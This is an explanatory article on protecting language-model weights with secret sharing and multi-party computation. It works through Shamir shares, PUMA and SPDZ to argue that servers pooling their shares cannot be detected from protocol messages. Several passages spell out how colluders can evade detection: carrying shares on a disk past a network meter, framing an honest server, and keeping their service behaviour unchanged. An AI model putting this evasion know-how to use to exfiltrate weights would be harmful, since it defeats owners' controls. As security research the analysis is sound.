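# Why covert and malicious security models cannot detect share holders who pool their shares

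## Secret-shared model weights and what pooling means

Secret sharing splits a value into shares so that a set number of them recovers the value and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The owner of an AI model can split the model's weights this way and give the shares to several servers. The servers then run the model using secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of protocols that let several parties compute a function of private or shared data and learn only the agreed output. No single server sees the weights. But if enough servers pool their shares, by copying them and combining the copies outside the protocol, they can rebuild the weights. Cryptographic defences that catch servers sending false messages cannot detect this, because pooling requires no false messages.

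The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what the model has learned. A large language model has billions of them. They cost far more to produce than to use. RAND (2024), a research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, against an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Whoever copies the weights avoids the training cost and can use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. Companies that keep their weights closed can put safeguards around a model, as the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News for *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, but people who run the weights themselves can bypass those safeguards.

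An owner may still want to run the model on machines that somebody else controls. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that customers ask laboratories to do this, and that once the weights have left, the laboratory has no technical means of enforcing the contract. One answer is to guard the machines. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) lists 262 security controls against organised cybercrime and insiders. Secret sharing instead removes the single place where the weights are stored. Companies already do this with login keys. *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) describes a key server split into two hosts, which run different software and are controlled by different parts of the organisation, so that an intruder has to break into both.

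Researchers have also applied secret sharing to AI models. In *Federated Inference* (2026), a model provider splits its parameters into additive shares, random-looking numbers that sum to the true ones, and gives each computing party one set. *FuseFSS* (2026) covers language models run by two servers. By default, it hides the client's data and leaves the weights public, but it also works with secret-shared weights. This two-server arrangement is usually called "two non-colluding servers", after its crucial assumption.

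### One weight, three shares

Adi Shamir and George Blakley each devised a way to share secrets in 1979. Shamir's is simpler and relies on the fact that two points determine a line, three determine a parabola, and so on. Suppose an owner has a single weight, 42, and wants any two of three servers to be able to recover it. The threshold, t, is the number of holders needed to recover the secret, so here t = 2.

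All arithmetic is modulo 97, which means that after every step one keeps only the remainder on division by 97. (Real weights are fractions, so the owner first rounds them to whole numbers and uses a much larger modulus.) The owner picks a slope at random from 0 to 96, say 17, and draws the line

f(x) = 42 + 17x.

The weight is the height of the line at x = 0. Server 1 receives f(1) = 59, server 2 receives f(2) = 76 and server 3 receives f(3) = 93.

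Server 1's share, 59, is the sum of the weight and the slope, but server 1 knows neither of them. For any weight w it guesses, only the slope 59 − w fits. The table lists a few guesses, with the share that server 2 would hold if each were right.

| Guess at the weight | Slope that makes server 1's share 59 | Server 2's share in that case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 21 |
| 1 | 58 | 20 |
| 42 | 17 | 76 |
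| 59 | 0 | 59 |
| 60 | 96 | 58 |
| 96 | 60 | 22 |

All 97 guesses have such a row. Since the owner chose the slope at random, each weight would have produced the share 59 with the same probability, 1/97. The share therefore gives server 1 no information about the weight, however much computing power it has.

The last column lists the share server 2 would hold under each guess. These shares are all different, so once server 1 learns that server 2 holds 76, only one row is left. Twice the first share minus the second gives the secret, 2·59 − 76 = 42. Servers 2 and 3 can also recover it from their shares, with 3·76 − 2·93 = 42.

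The slope has to be random over the whole range, including zero, because if the owner avoided slope 0, server 1 could rule out the weight 59. The modulus also has to be prime. Modulo 96, server 2's share would be the weight plus an even number, so server 2 could tell whether the weight was odd or even.

For a higher threshold, the owner replaces the line with a polynomial of degree t − 1, whose constant term is the weight and whose other coefficients are random. Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, gives the proof of secrecy in a few lines. Take any t − 1 shares and add a guess at the weight, as the point at x = 0. That makes t points, and exactly one polynomial of degree at most t − 1 passes through them. So every guess fits with exactly one choice of coefficients, all choices are equally likely, and the shares favour no guess over another. Evans and his co-authors write the property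 as an equation. For any two secrets a and b, and any list v of fewer than t shares,

Pr[v, if the secret is a] = Pr[v, if the secret is b].

The probability runs over the owner's random choices. A second property, correctness, requires that any t shares always give back the secret.

With t = 10, nine shares leave all 97 candidates possible, just as no shares would, and the tenth leaves only one. A coalition, meaning the set of share holders who cooperate against the owner, therefore learns nothing about the secret until it has t members, and then it learns the whole secret. In one of Shamir's examples, any three executives of a company can sign a cheque, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. The threshold sets how many accomplices are needed, but it gives no protection once that many cooperate.

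(Conventions differ on the letter. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) uses t for the degree of the polynomial, so that t + 1 shares recover the secret. Here t shares always do.)

To share a whole model, the owner repeats this procedure for every weight, with fresh random numbers each time. If the owner used the slope 17 again for a second weight of 50, server 1 would hold 59 and 67, which differ by 8, just as the two weights do. *FuseFSS* forbids reusing its random masks for the same reason. Each share is about as large as the number it hides, so each server stores a file roughly the size of the model.

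Shamir also pointed out that the owner can periodically redraw the line without changing the secret. With slope 5 the shares become 47, 52 and 57, and combining an old share of 59 with a new share of 52 gives 2·59 − 52 = 66, which is wrong. This defeats a burglar who breaks into one server this year and another the next. It doesn't stop two servers from pooling shares they hold at the same time, because those shares come from the same line.

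### Pooling and cheating by message

In passive pooling, members of a coalition copy their shares and combine them outside the protocol, while sending every protocol message exactly as instructed. In the example, server 1 privately sends the number 59 to server 2, server 2 subtracts 76 from 118, and both continue to serve the model's users correctly. They can do this before the first user arrives, because they have everything they need once the owner delivers the shares.

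Share holders can pool their shares without bringing them together in one place. Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues (*Secret Sharing with Snitching*, 2024) point out that colluders can run their own MPC protocol with their shares as inputs and extract whatever they want about the secret without showing each other their shares. Two servers that distrust each other could run a secret-shared model this way, privately and for their own purposes, without either one holding the assembled weights.

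Sending a false message, unlike pooling shares, leaves evidence. Suppose that 42 is now an output of the computation, shared along the same line, and that each server sends its share to the client who asked for it. Server 1 sends 60 instead of 59. A client who uses only the first two shares gets 2·60 − 76 = 44 instead of 42. A client who looks at all three sees 60, 76 and 93. The steps between them are 16 and 17, but shares on a line would have equal steps, so the client knows that some server sent a false share, though not which one.

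Other kinds of cheating also work through the messages a party sends. In some protocols one party builds a garbled circuit, an encrypted form of a computation, for another party to evaluate, and a dishonest builder can encrypt the wrong computation. In the protocol from *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010), the builder must send several copies, and the other party opens all but one for inspection. A server may also compute a product incorrectly and pass it on. In each case an honest party receives a faulty object, and the designer must give that party a test that the object will probably fail. Bormet, Dziembowski and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in work on blockchains, where participants can detect and punish active misbehaviour, but leaking information is often impossible to detect.

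Cryptographers model dishonest parties as controlled by a single adversary, and classify adversaries by what those parties are willing to do. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more from the views of the parties it controls. A party's view consists of its input, its random choices and the messages it receives. Evans and his co-authors include colluding parties who pool their views, so passive pooling is semi-honest behaviour. A malicious adversary may make its parties depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending false values or falling silent. It can also do everything a semi-honest adversary can, and may choose to do only that. A covert adversary, which Aumann and Lindell introduced, may also depart from the protocol but does not want the honest parties to catch it. Protocols with covert security give those parties at least a fixed chance ε, called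 the deterrence factor, of catching any attempt to cheat. Cheating here has a technical meaning, based on what would be possible if a trusted party did the computation.

The weakest of these models already includes pooling, but only up to the corruption bound, the largest number of dishonest parties for which a protocol's security proof holds. *MPC Protocols with Passive Security* (Cramer, Damgård and Nielsen, 2015) gives a typical guarantee that if fewer than half of the players pool all their information after the run, they learn nothing beyond their own inputs and outputs. With three servers, fewer than half means one, and a single server has nobody to pool with. Two servers exceed the bound, so the guarantee does not apply to them.

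### Who might notice

Three observers could in principle notice that servers 1 and 2 have pooled their shares: the remaining server, the owner, and an outside judge who receives a complaint from either of them.

The remaining server is the natural candidate to detect pooling, since it constantly exchanges messages with the other two, but there isn't always a remaining server. In the two-server setting of *FuseFSS*, or wherever recovery requires every share, a coalition large enough to rebuild the weights includes every share holder.

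Dziembowski and colleagues state that when t holders send each other their shares, the dealer (the party who handed out the shares, here the model's owner) cannot determine that this happened unless she has access to an unprotected channel between them. That exception could matter for model weights. RAND puts frontier models at terabytes of storage and argues that their size makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor, and a share file is about as big as the model. But the owner would have to watch the servers' network connections, which depends on physical and contractual access, not on the protocol. Monitoring would also fail if one organisation secretly ran both servers, because the shares would not need to cross any network the owner could watch.

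It is hard to prove to a judge that a server leaked its share. The owner could sign each share before handing it out, so that a signed share in the wrong hands would incriminate the server it came from, but Dziembowski and colleagues reject this because colluders can remove the signature and send only the number. Knowing a server's share is also weak evidence that the server leaked it. Once servers 1 and 2 have the line, they can compute server 3's share as 2·76 − 59 = 93 and present it as evidence that server 3 leaked. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem that, in an ordinary threshold scheme, a coalition that has reached the threshold can frame any other party because the parties are interchangeable.

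Some proposals try to get around this by using evidence from outside the messages of an ordinary MPC run. Dziembowski and colleagues redesign the sharing so that recovering the secret illegally leaves at least one colluder with a proof to take to a judge. Gong and colleagues reward the first party to prove knowledge of the secret and fine the others, in the hope that rational colluders will not trust each other. Traceable secret sharing, which *Towards Public Tracing* (Dey, Hajra and colleagues, 2026) develops further, starts from a reconstruction program that corrupt servers have built from their shares. All three depend on a colluder coming forward or on someone discovering a product of the collusion.

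The standard security models concern those messages, and they differ considerably in what they let honest parties check. For each model, the question is whether the third server, the owner or the judge receives anything different when two servers pool their shares but still send what the protocol tells them to send.

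## Three servers running a language model on shared weights

PUMA lets three servers run a language model without any of them seeing the weights or the user's prompt. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2023) used it to run LLaMA-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights. As far as they knew, nobody had run such a large model under MPC before. PUMA is secure against a semi-honest adversary that controls at most one of the three servers. It has no defences against false messages, so it shows what pooling looks like before such defences are added.

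The model's owner and the client each split their data and send the shares to the three servers. The servers compute on the shares and return shares of the answer, which the client combines. The owner or the client may also run one of the servers.

PUMA uses replicated secret sharing, which is simpler than Shamir's scheme. The owner breaks each weight into three random-looking pieces that sum to it, and gives each server two of the three. To share the weight 42 modulo 97, the owner picks two pieces at random, say 15 and 60, and sets the third to 42 − 15 − 60 = −33, which is 64 modulo 97. The client splits an input of 5 into 30, 20 and 52 in the same way.

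| | Pieces of the weight 42 | Pieces of the input 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 15 and 60 | 30 and 20 |
| Server 2 | 60 and 64 | 20 and 52 |
| Server 3 | 64 and 15 | 52 and 30 |

Server 1 lacks the third piece, so it learns nothing about the weight, just like the holder of a single Shamir share. But any two servers together hold all three pieces, so the threshold t is 2. Server 2 only has to send server 1 the number 64, and server 1 can add 15 + 60 + 64 to get the weight.

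The modulus doesn't have to be prime in this scheme, because the secrecy comes from adding random numbers. PUMA works modulo 2^64 and stores each fraction with 18 binary digits after the point, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 131,072. Each server holds two eight-byte pieces for every weight, or about 112 GB for LLaMA-7B. An ordinary copy at 16 bits per weight takes about 14 GB.

### Multiplying shared numbers

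A language model spends most of its effort multiplying numbers and adding up the results. Addition needs no messages, since each server can add the pieces it holds. Multiplication is harder. Written out in pieces, 42·5 is (15 + 60 + 64)·(30 + 20 + 52), which expands into nine products. For each of the nine, at least one server holds both factors, and PUMA assigns every product to exactly one server:

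- Server 1 computes 15·30 + 60·30 + 15·20 = 2550, which is 28 modulo 97.
- Server 2 computes 60·20 + 64·20 + 60·52 = 5600, which is 71.
- Server 3 computes 64·52 + 15·52 + 64·30 = 6028, which is 14.

These sum to 113, or 16 modulo 97, and 42·5 = 210 is also 16 modulo 97. Each server now has one of the three pieces of the product but needs two for the next multiplication, so each must send its piece to a neighbour.

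Sending the pieces as they are would leak information. Suppose server 2 sent 71 to server 1. Server 1 knows how server 2 computed that number and every value used except the third pieces of the weight and the input. It could therefore work out that the weight plus three times the input equals 57 modulo 97. If it could then guess the client's input, it could calculate the weight.

The servers therefore add masks that cancel out. Each pair of servers agrees on a secret seed during setup, and both members of the pair use it to generate the same random-looking numbers. Say servers 1 and 3 generate 63, servers 1 and 2 generate 23, and servers 2 and 3 generate 12. Each server subtracts one of its two numbers from the other:

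- Server 1's mask is 63 − 23 = 40, so it sends 28 + 40 = 68 to server 3.
- Server 2's mask is 23 − 12 = 11, so it sends 71 + 11 = 82 to server 1.
- Server 3's mask is 12 − 63 = −51, or 46, so it sends 14 + 46 = 60 to server 2.

The masks sum to 97, which is zero modulo 97, so 68 + 82 + 60 still gives 16. Server 1 now holds 68 and 82, server 2 holds 82 and 60, and server 3 holds 60 and 68. This is the same arrangement as at the start, so the servers can begin the next multiplication. Server 1 can't remove the mask from 82 because it doesn't have the number 12.

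Real models also need functions that addition and multiplication can't express exactly. One is GeLU, a curve that many language models apply between layers. PUMA replaces it with zero below −4, two polynomials between −4 and 3, and the input itself above 3. The error is never more than about 0.014. The servers can't see which range the input falls in, so they compute every branch and use secret-shared bits to select the right one. The approximations seem to reduce accuracy very little. Dong and colleagues found that scores on three standard language tests changed by at most 0.011.

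### Speed and scale

PUMA took 200 seconds to produce one token from an eight-token prompt with LLaMA-7B, and the servers exchanged about 1.8 GB of data. Producing two tokens took 365 seconds. Each server had 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory, and a message and its reply took a tenth of a millisecond. Servers in distant data centres would be slower.

Ordinary inference is much faster. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) estimates that seven of Nvidia's H100 chips can run Llama 3 70B, a model ten times larger than the one PUMA ran, at 107 tokens per second. That is more than 20,000 times PUMA's speed, partly because PUMA ran on general-purpose processors. The gap is also large for smaller models. *SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites earlier work in which BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, took less than a second without encryption and more than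 60 seconds under MPC. Functions such as GeLU accounted for over 77% of the MPC time.

Small models now run much faster. PUMA needed 74 seconds to run the larger version of BERT on a 128-token text. *FuseFSS* reports about 3 seconds for the same model and length, on two servers with modern graphics chips. These times somewhat overstate the improvement, because the newer system's servers also need about 37 GB of single-use key material for every inference, which somebody has to generate and deliver beforehand.

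It is less clear whether any of this carries over to large models. In *CRYPTPEFT*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that the usual optimisations help less as models grow and may become infeasible for extremely large ones. They instead keep most of the model public and run only a small, privately trained add-on under MPC. Inference then takes far fewer resources, but this doesn't help an owner who needs to keep the whole model secret.

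*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of security in hosted language models. It found that cryptographic inference remains orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference, and that most evaluations of it stop at models the size of BERT. *MOAI* (2026) runs an 8-billion-weight model under homomorphic encryption, which lets one machine compute on encrypted data, but it still used an eight-token input for comparison with PUMA.

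No one is publicly known to host a frontier model on secret-shared weights. Companies that want to protect data on a running server instead use hardware isolation, which seals off part of a machine from its operator, as Apple does in its Private Cloud Compute service. Hardware isolation on recent Nvidia chips slows most language-model queries by less than 7%, according to Zhou and colleagues. The question of detecting pooling therefore concerns a laboratory design that an owner might adopt if its overhead keeps falling.

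### What semi-honest security means

Cryptographers define the security of a protocol like PUMA by comparing it with an imaginary one. The definition has four steps.

1. Imagine an ideal model with a trusted party. The owner gives it the weights and the client gives it the prompt. It computes the answer and returns it to the client. The servers receive nothing.
2. Now run the real protocol. Choose a set C of corrupt parties, have everyone follow the instructions, and write down the view of every party in C, together with the outputs of all the parties.
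3. Look for a simulator. This is an algorithm that knows only what the parties in C would have known in the ideal model, and must write a fake version of their views.
4. The protocol is secure if some simulator works for every set C within the corruption bound and for all inputs. It works if no efficient test can tell the fake views from the real ones, given the parties' outputs.

Being unable to tell the real run from the simulated one means that, for any efficient yes-or-no test on the views and outputs, the probability of a yes differs between the two runs by at most a negligible amount. A negligible amount is one that shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial as the cryptographic keys get longer.

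If a simulator exists, the corrupt parties learned nothing extra, because they could also have computed anything they can compute from their real views from fake ones, which the simulator generates without access to the weights.

In the multiplication above, let C contain only server 1. Its view consists of seven numbers: the pieces 15, 60, 30 and 20, the mask ingredients 63 and 23, and the incoming message 82. The first four are random because the owner and the client chose them that way. The next two come from the seeds. The last contains the ingredient 12, which server 1 doesn't know, so it also looks random. The simulator can therefore pick seven random numbers from 0 to 96, and nobody can distinguish them from the real view without breaking the random-number generator. Repeating this for every multiplication simulates a longer run.

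If C contains servers 1 and 2, the simulator fails. The real views now include all three pieces of the weight, which sum to 42. The simulator must produce three pieces with the right sum without being given the weight. However it chooses them, there is some weight that their sum equals with probability at most 1/97. A test that compares the sum with that weight would accept every real run and at most one in 97 simulated runs. PUMA's corruption bound of one is therefore a limit of the scheme itself, and no proof could raise it.

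### A single adversary with every corrupt party's view

In the second step, the corrupt servers follow the protocol, and the definition then collects their views in one list. It has no step in which server 1 sends its shares to server 2, and no record of whether the servers pooled their shares. The same set C therefore describes two corrupt servers that never contact each other and two that share everything.

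Bayatbabolghani and Blanton (2018) write the combined view of a set of parties as the union of their separate views. *A Full Proof of the BGW Protocol for Perfectly-Secure Multiparty Computation* (Asharov and Lindell, 2011) gives one adversary control of every corrupt party and fixes the set of corrupt parties before the protocol runs.

Assuming that dishonest servers share everything makes the guarantee stronger. A designer can't list all the ways they might communicate, but a protocol that is safe when they share everything is also safe when they share less. Because of this assumption, the definition can't express whether two particular servers have pooled their shares. A definition that could would have to treat the corrupt parties as separate adversaries, as the definitions of collusion-free protocols do.

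Descriptions of individual systems sometimes obscure the assumption that parties do not pool their shares. In *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025), the three parties are the model's owner, the data owner and a computing assistant. The stated guarantee is that no party can learn anything about the weights as long as all of them follow the protocol. This holds only for one party at a time. The data owner and the assistant can recover the weights by pooling their shares, even though both are following the protocol and the guarantee, read literally, would cover them.

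### How many servers join the coalition

For a system with n servers and threshold t, what pooling achieves depends on the size of the coalition.

If fewer than t servers pool their shares, they learn nothing about the weights, and the simulator can generate all their views together. This case is trivial in PUMA, where t is two, because a single server has no one to pool shares with.

A coalition of at least t but fewer than n servers recovers the weights, and the security proof no longer applies. At least one server is still honest, such as server 3 when servers 1 and 2 pool their shares.

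When all n servers join the coalition, as both must in a two-server system, no honest server is left. The owner and the client are still outside it, but they see only what the servers send them.

Adding servers and raising the threshold may not solve the problem, because some protocols limit how high the threshold can go. Asharov and Lindell analyse a 1988 protocol that multiplies Shamir shares. When the servers' points lie on two lines, the products of those points lie on a parabola, which takes three points to determine instead of two. In general, multiplying with a threshold of t requires at least 2t − 1 servers. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) tests secure inference with as many as 63 parties. With 63 servers, the 1988 protocol's threshold can't exceed 32, so a coalition of 32 could recover the weights even if the other 31 servers remained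 honest.

Adding servers helps only if different people control them. The 63 parties ran on eleven Alibaba Cloud machines, and PUMA's three servers were also from Alibaba Cloud. That is fine for measuring speed, but in a real service it would give one company physical control of all the shares.

### Why no test on the messages can detect pooling

Suppose servers 1 and 2 may have pooled their shares, and everyone else (server 3, the owner, the client and any judge they consult) wants to find out. These parties may combine everything they have seen and use unlimited computing power.

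Two runs of the protocol use the same weights, prompts and random choices. In the first, servers 1 and 2 follow the instructions and keep their shares to themselves. In the second, they still follow the instructions but also pool their shares over a private channel.

A protocol specifies how each party computes its next message from its input, its random choices and the messages it has received so far. Each party starts with the same input and random choices in both runs, so its first message is the same. If all the messages up to some point are the same, the next ones are too, so by induction every protocol message is identical in the two runs. The outsiders' inputs and random choices are also identical, so their views are identical.

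This holds for every possible set of random choices. Averaging over them, any particular view v has the same probability either way:

Pr[outsiders see v, if the servers pooled] = Pr[outsiders see v, if they did not].

A test is a rule for deciding, given the outsiders' view v, whether to raise an alarm. It may involve chance, but its probability of raising an alarm depends only on v. Since each v has the same probability with pooling as without it, the test raises an alarm equally often in both cases. Evans and his co-authors define the statistical distance between two distributions as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes. No test's alarm rate can differ between the two distributions by more than this distance, which is zero for the outsiders' views with and without pooling.

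A test that raises a false alarm 1% of the time will catch 1% of poolings. A test can catch every pooling only if it also flags every pair of servers that hasn't pooled its shares. Combining the results of a thousand different tests doesn't help, because the combination is also a test, with the same limit.

An alarm shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the probability that servers 1 and 2 have pooled their shares. If they have pooled in 5% of 10,000 deployments like this one, there are 500 deployments with pooling and 9,500 without. A test that raises an alarm 1% of the time, whether or not the servers have pooled, will flag 5 of the 500 and 95 of the 9,500. Pooling is then present in 5 of the 100 flagged deployments and 495 of the 9,900 unflagged ones, which is 5% of each group. A test that caught 90% of poolings with the same false-alarm rate would flag 450 deployments with pooling and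 95 without, so an alarm would raise the estimated probability of pooling from 5% to about 83%.

The proof also covers an owner who sends trick prompts, redraws the shares, or chooses each new challenge based on the last answer. The challenges are messages, and the servers answer them exactly as they would if they had not pooled their shares. The proof does not depend on PUMA's particular messages or on how many servers have joined the coalition.

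### Conditions on the argument

The proof assumes that nobody outside the coalition observes the private channel. In PUMA, server 1 lacks one eight-byte piece of each weight, so server 2 would have to send it about 56 GB to reveal all of LLaMA-7B. RAND notes that large files are easier to monitor, and an owner who metered the connection might notice the extra 56 GB because the amount of protocol traffic is predictable. However, the servers already exchange about 1.8 GB per token, so the extra traffic would equal that of only about thirty tokens. They could also avoid the meter by using another connection or carrying the data on a disk.

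The argument also assumes that the coalition keeps sending the same messages as before. Operators who have recovered the weights may neglect the service, so that their servers answer late or not at all. If the client runs one of the servers, it may stop sending prompts because it can now run the model itself. An owner who watched for such changes might do better than chance at detecting collusion. But the test would detect only the change in behaviour, which colluders can avoid by carrying on as usual.

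The equal-views proof covers only evidence from the protocol, so other evidence could still justify raising the 5% suspicion. A server's logs might show that some other program read the share file, copying and combining the shares might take enough processor time to delay the replies, or an employee might reveal the pooling.

Later use of the model is also evidence from outside the protocol, but it can be ambiguous. If a rival launches a suspiciously similar model, the servers may have pooled their shares, or the rival may have learned from the model's answers. Dong and colleagues note that PUMA does not protect against attacks that use those answers. Zhou and colleagues describe one such attack that extracted the weights of a layer of OpenAI's production models through the public interface for less than $20. An exact copy of all the weights would be much harder to explain by an attack of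 this kind, but a thief could also have taken it from the owner, who still has the original.

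## Authenticated shares and other defences against malicious parties

PUMA's servers accept each other's messages without checking them. If server 2 sent 83 instead of 82, the servers would continue with a wrong product and the client would receive a wrong answer, with no sign of the error. In a protocol with malicious security, the honest parties either get the right output or detect a problem and stop.

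SPDZ achieves this by attaching a secret tag to every shared number. Damgård, Pastro and colleagues introduced the protocol in *Multiparty Computation from Somewhat Homomorphic Encryption* (2012) and proved it secure even if all but one of the servers are malicious. SPDZ splits each number into one piece per server, and recovering the number takes all the pieces. With three servers, the threshold t is therefore 3 and the corruption bound is 2.

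### Tagging a weight

The tag is a message authentication code (MAC), a number that is hard to produce without a secret key. SPDZ uses one key for every shared number, and a number's tag is the key times the number, modulo a prime. No server has the whole key. Each server has a random piece of it, along with a piece of every number and every tag.

Take the weight 42 again, modulo 97, and let the key be 23. The tag is 23·42 = 966, which is 93 modulo 97.

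| | Piece of the key 23 | Piece of the weight 42 | Piece of the tag 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server 1 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
| Server 2 | 8 | 60 | 41 |
| Server 3 | 10 | 64 | 22 |

The servers use the tags when they open a number, which they do by each announcing their piece and adding up all the pieces. They never open a weight in a real run, but suppose they open this one. The check subtracts the key times the opened number from the tag. If every server was honest, the result is 93 − 23·42 = −873, which is 0 modulo 97. If server 1 announces 16 instead of 15, the opened number is 43 and the result is 93 − 23·43 = −896, which is 74 modulo 97. Because the result isn't 0, the servers stop.

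If server 1 adds 1 to its piece of the weight, it must also add the key, 23, to its piece of the tag to avoid detection. But it has only its own piece of the key, which is 5. The other pieces are random, so given what server 1 has, the key is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, and it guesses the right correction with probability 1/97. The probability is the same for any other nonzero change d to the weight. The tag must then change by 23d, and because the modulus is prime, each possible key gives a different correction. Servers 1 and 2 together still lack one piece of the key, so they can't do better than 1/97 either.

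Damgård and his co-authors tested SPDZ with a 64-bit prime, which lowers the probability of a correct guess to about one in 18 quintillion.

Checking the tags requires the key, but anyone who knows the key can forge tags. SPDZ avoids this problem by delaying the check. The servers use opened numbers straight away and check them all together just before they open the output. Each server first commits to its piece of the tag by sending a sealed version that it can't change later. The servers reveal the key only after they have all committed, so a cheater learns it too late to forge a tag.

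Once the key is public, its tags no longer protect anything, which is a problem for a model that has to answer many prompts. Later versions of SPDZ keep the key secret. Each server computes part of the check from its own pieces, and the servers add the parts together. For the false opening of 43, the three parts are 9, 85 and 77, which again sum to 74 modulo 97.

When the servers check all the openings together, errors might cancel. If a cheater added 1 to one number and subtracted 1 from another, a plain sum would still be correct. So the servers draw a random number e after the openings, and multiply the first opened number by e, the second by e², and so on before adding. Now the two errors cancel only if e − e² = 0, which happens for 2 of the 97 possible values, e = 0 and e = 1. With T opened numbers, errors can cancel for at most T values of e. Producing one token with LLaMA-7B might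 involve 14 billion openings, two for each weight, but with a 64-bit prime the probability that errors would cancel is still below one in a billion.

### Multiplying tagged numbers

Adding two tags gives the tag of the sum, since 23a + 23b = 23(a + b). Each multiplication uses up three secret random numbers, which the servers share and tag in advance. The third is the product of the other two. In this example they are 30, 11 and 39, where 30·11 = 330 is 39 modulo 97.

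To multiply the weight 42 by the input 5, the servers open 42 − 30 = 12 and 5 − 11 = −6. The random numbers 30 and 11 hide the weight and the input. The servers then use their pieces to compute 39 + 12·11 − 6·30 − 12·6 = −81. Both −81 and the true product, 42·5 = 210, equal 16 modulo 97. The tags are meant to catch a cheater who falsifies its contribution to the 12 or the −6. The prepared numbers could also be wrong, so the servers test each set against a second set, then discard the second set.

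Preparation takes most of the time. With three servers, Damgård and his co-authors needed about 13 milliseconds to prepare one multiplication and 0.05 milliseconds to carry it out. At those speeds, preparing one multiplication for each of LLaMA-7B's weights would take nearly three years, and carrying them all out would take four days. They also assumed that somebody had already set up the encryption keys for the preparation phase. *Practical Covertly Secure MPC for Dishonest Majority* (Damgård, Keller and colleagues, 2012) presents a protocol for generating those keys.

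The communication needed for malicious security has since fallen considerably. Li and Song (2026), in *Malicious Security Comes Free in SPDZ*, report a maliciously secure version in which n servers exchange 4n numbers per multiplication, the same as in the best semi-honest version. Earlier malicious versions needed at least 10n, or an additional kind of encryption. With three servers, the number falls from at least 30 to 12.

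### Pooling leaves the check at zero

The table gives the result of the check for several things the servers might do when they open the weight.

| What the servers do | Opened number | Tag | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| All follow the protocol | 42 | 93 | 0 |
| Server 1 adds 1 to its piece of the weight | 43 | 93 | 74 |
| Server 1 also adds 40 to its piece of the tag | 43 | 36 | 17 |
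| Server 1 adds 23 to its piece of the tag instead | 43 | 19 | 0 |
| Servers pool their pieces and announce the true ones | 42 | 93 | 0 |

In the fourth row, the check passes only because of a lucky guess. In the last row, it passes without one because it depends only on the pieces that the servers announce, and pooling doesn't change those.

If two of the three servers pool their pieces, they learn nothing about the weight, because they are still within the corruption bound. If all three pool them, they learn the weight, and no honest server is left to run the check. They also learn the key, since 5 + 8 + 10 = 23, and can then forge a tag for any number, so the tags no longer protect a client against false answers.

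### Proving that each message follows the protocol

A more general defence converts protocols with semi-honest security into protocols with malicious security. Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed how to do this in 1987. Cryptographers call the conversion a compiler because it takes one protocol and produces another. It changes the original protocol as follows.

1. Each party commits to its input at the start.
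2. The parties jointly generate each party's random numbers, so that the party knows its own numbers but can't choose them to suit itself. It is committed to these as well.
3. With every message, the sender gives a zero-knowledge proof that the message is correct. Such a proof convinces the others that a statement is true and tells them nothing else.

In the third step, the sender proves that the protocol's instructions produce this message, given its committed input and random numbers and the messages it has received so far. In the PUMA example, server 2 calculated 71 from its pieces, added a mask of 11 and sent 82. Under the compiler, it would commit to the pieces and the mask and prove that they lead to 82. It couldn't prove the same about 83, except with negligible probability, so the others would reject that message.

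The compiler therefore forces a malicious party either to behave as a semi-honest party would or to be caught. Servers that pool their shares already behave as semi-honest parties would. Server 2 can send the missing piece, 64, to server 1 over a private channel, and since 82 is correct, server 2 can still prove that it is.

Server 2 cannot use the compiler's proofs to show an owner that it has never given the 64 to anyone. Those proofs are about mathematical relations between messages and committed numbers, and giving another machine a copy of the 64 outside the protocol changes none of those relations.

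The compiler also inherits the corruption bound of the protocol it starts from. *Multi-Party Computation with Omnipresent Adversary* (Ghodosi and Pieprzyk, 2009) summarises the results of 1987. If the parties are semi-honest, n of them can compute any function without any group of fewer than n learning more than the output. If some are malicious, the parties can still compute any function as long as most of them are honest. Neither result limits what all n share holders can learn together.

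### Naming the cheater and auditing the output

A result of 74 from the SPDZ check shows that a server cheated, but not which one. The result would also be 74 if server 2 had announced 61 instead of 60. Damgård and his co-authors say that identifying the cheater is possible, but that they don't know how to do it without making the amount of work grow faster than the number of servers.

A protocol with identifiable abort lets all the honest parties identify the same cheater. This agreement is hard to achieve. In one design that predates SPDZ, every server's piece carries a separate tag for each of the other servers. If server 1 sends server 3 a false piece, server 3 can tell that server 1 sent it. But server 2 sees only an accusation and a denial, so it can't tell whether server 3 invented the accusation. To agree, the honest parties need evidence they can all check, such as signed messages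 or the compiler's proofs.

In publicly auditable MPC, the parties post commitments and proofs to a public record. Anyone can later use the record to verify that the output is correct for the committed inputs, even if every server was corrupt. This would help a client of the three SPDZ servers above, because the client could no longer rely on the tags once the servers had pooled the key.

Both defences concern the computation. Identifiable abort establishes who broke the protocol, and an audit establishes whether the output is right. When servers pool their shares but otherwise follow the protocol, nobody has broken it and the output is right. The public record is also the same as it would have been without pooling, by the equal-views argument. A clean audit therefore does not show that the owner's weights are still secret.

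### A language model with malicious security

Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) describe *Mosformer* as the first three-server system with malicious security that efficiently runs language models such as BERT and GPT-2. It shares the weights the same way as PUMA and tolerates one malicious server. If that server cheats, the others stop.

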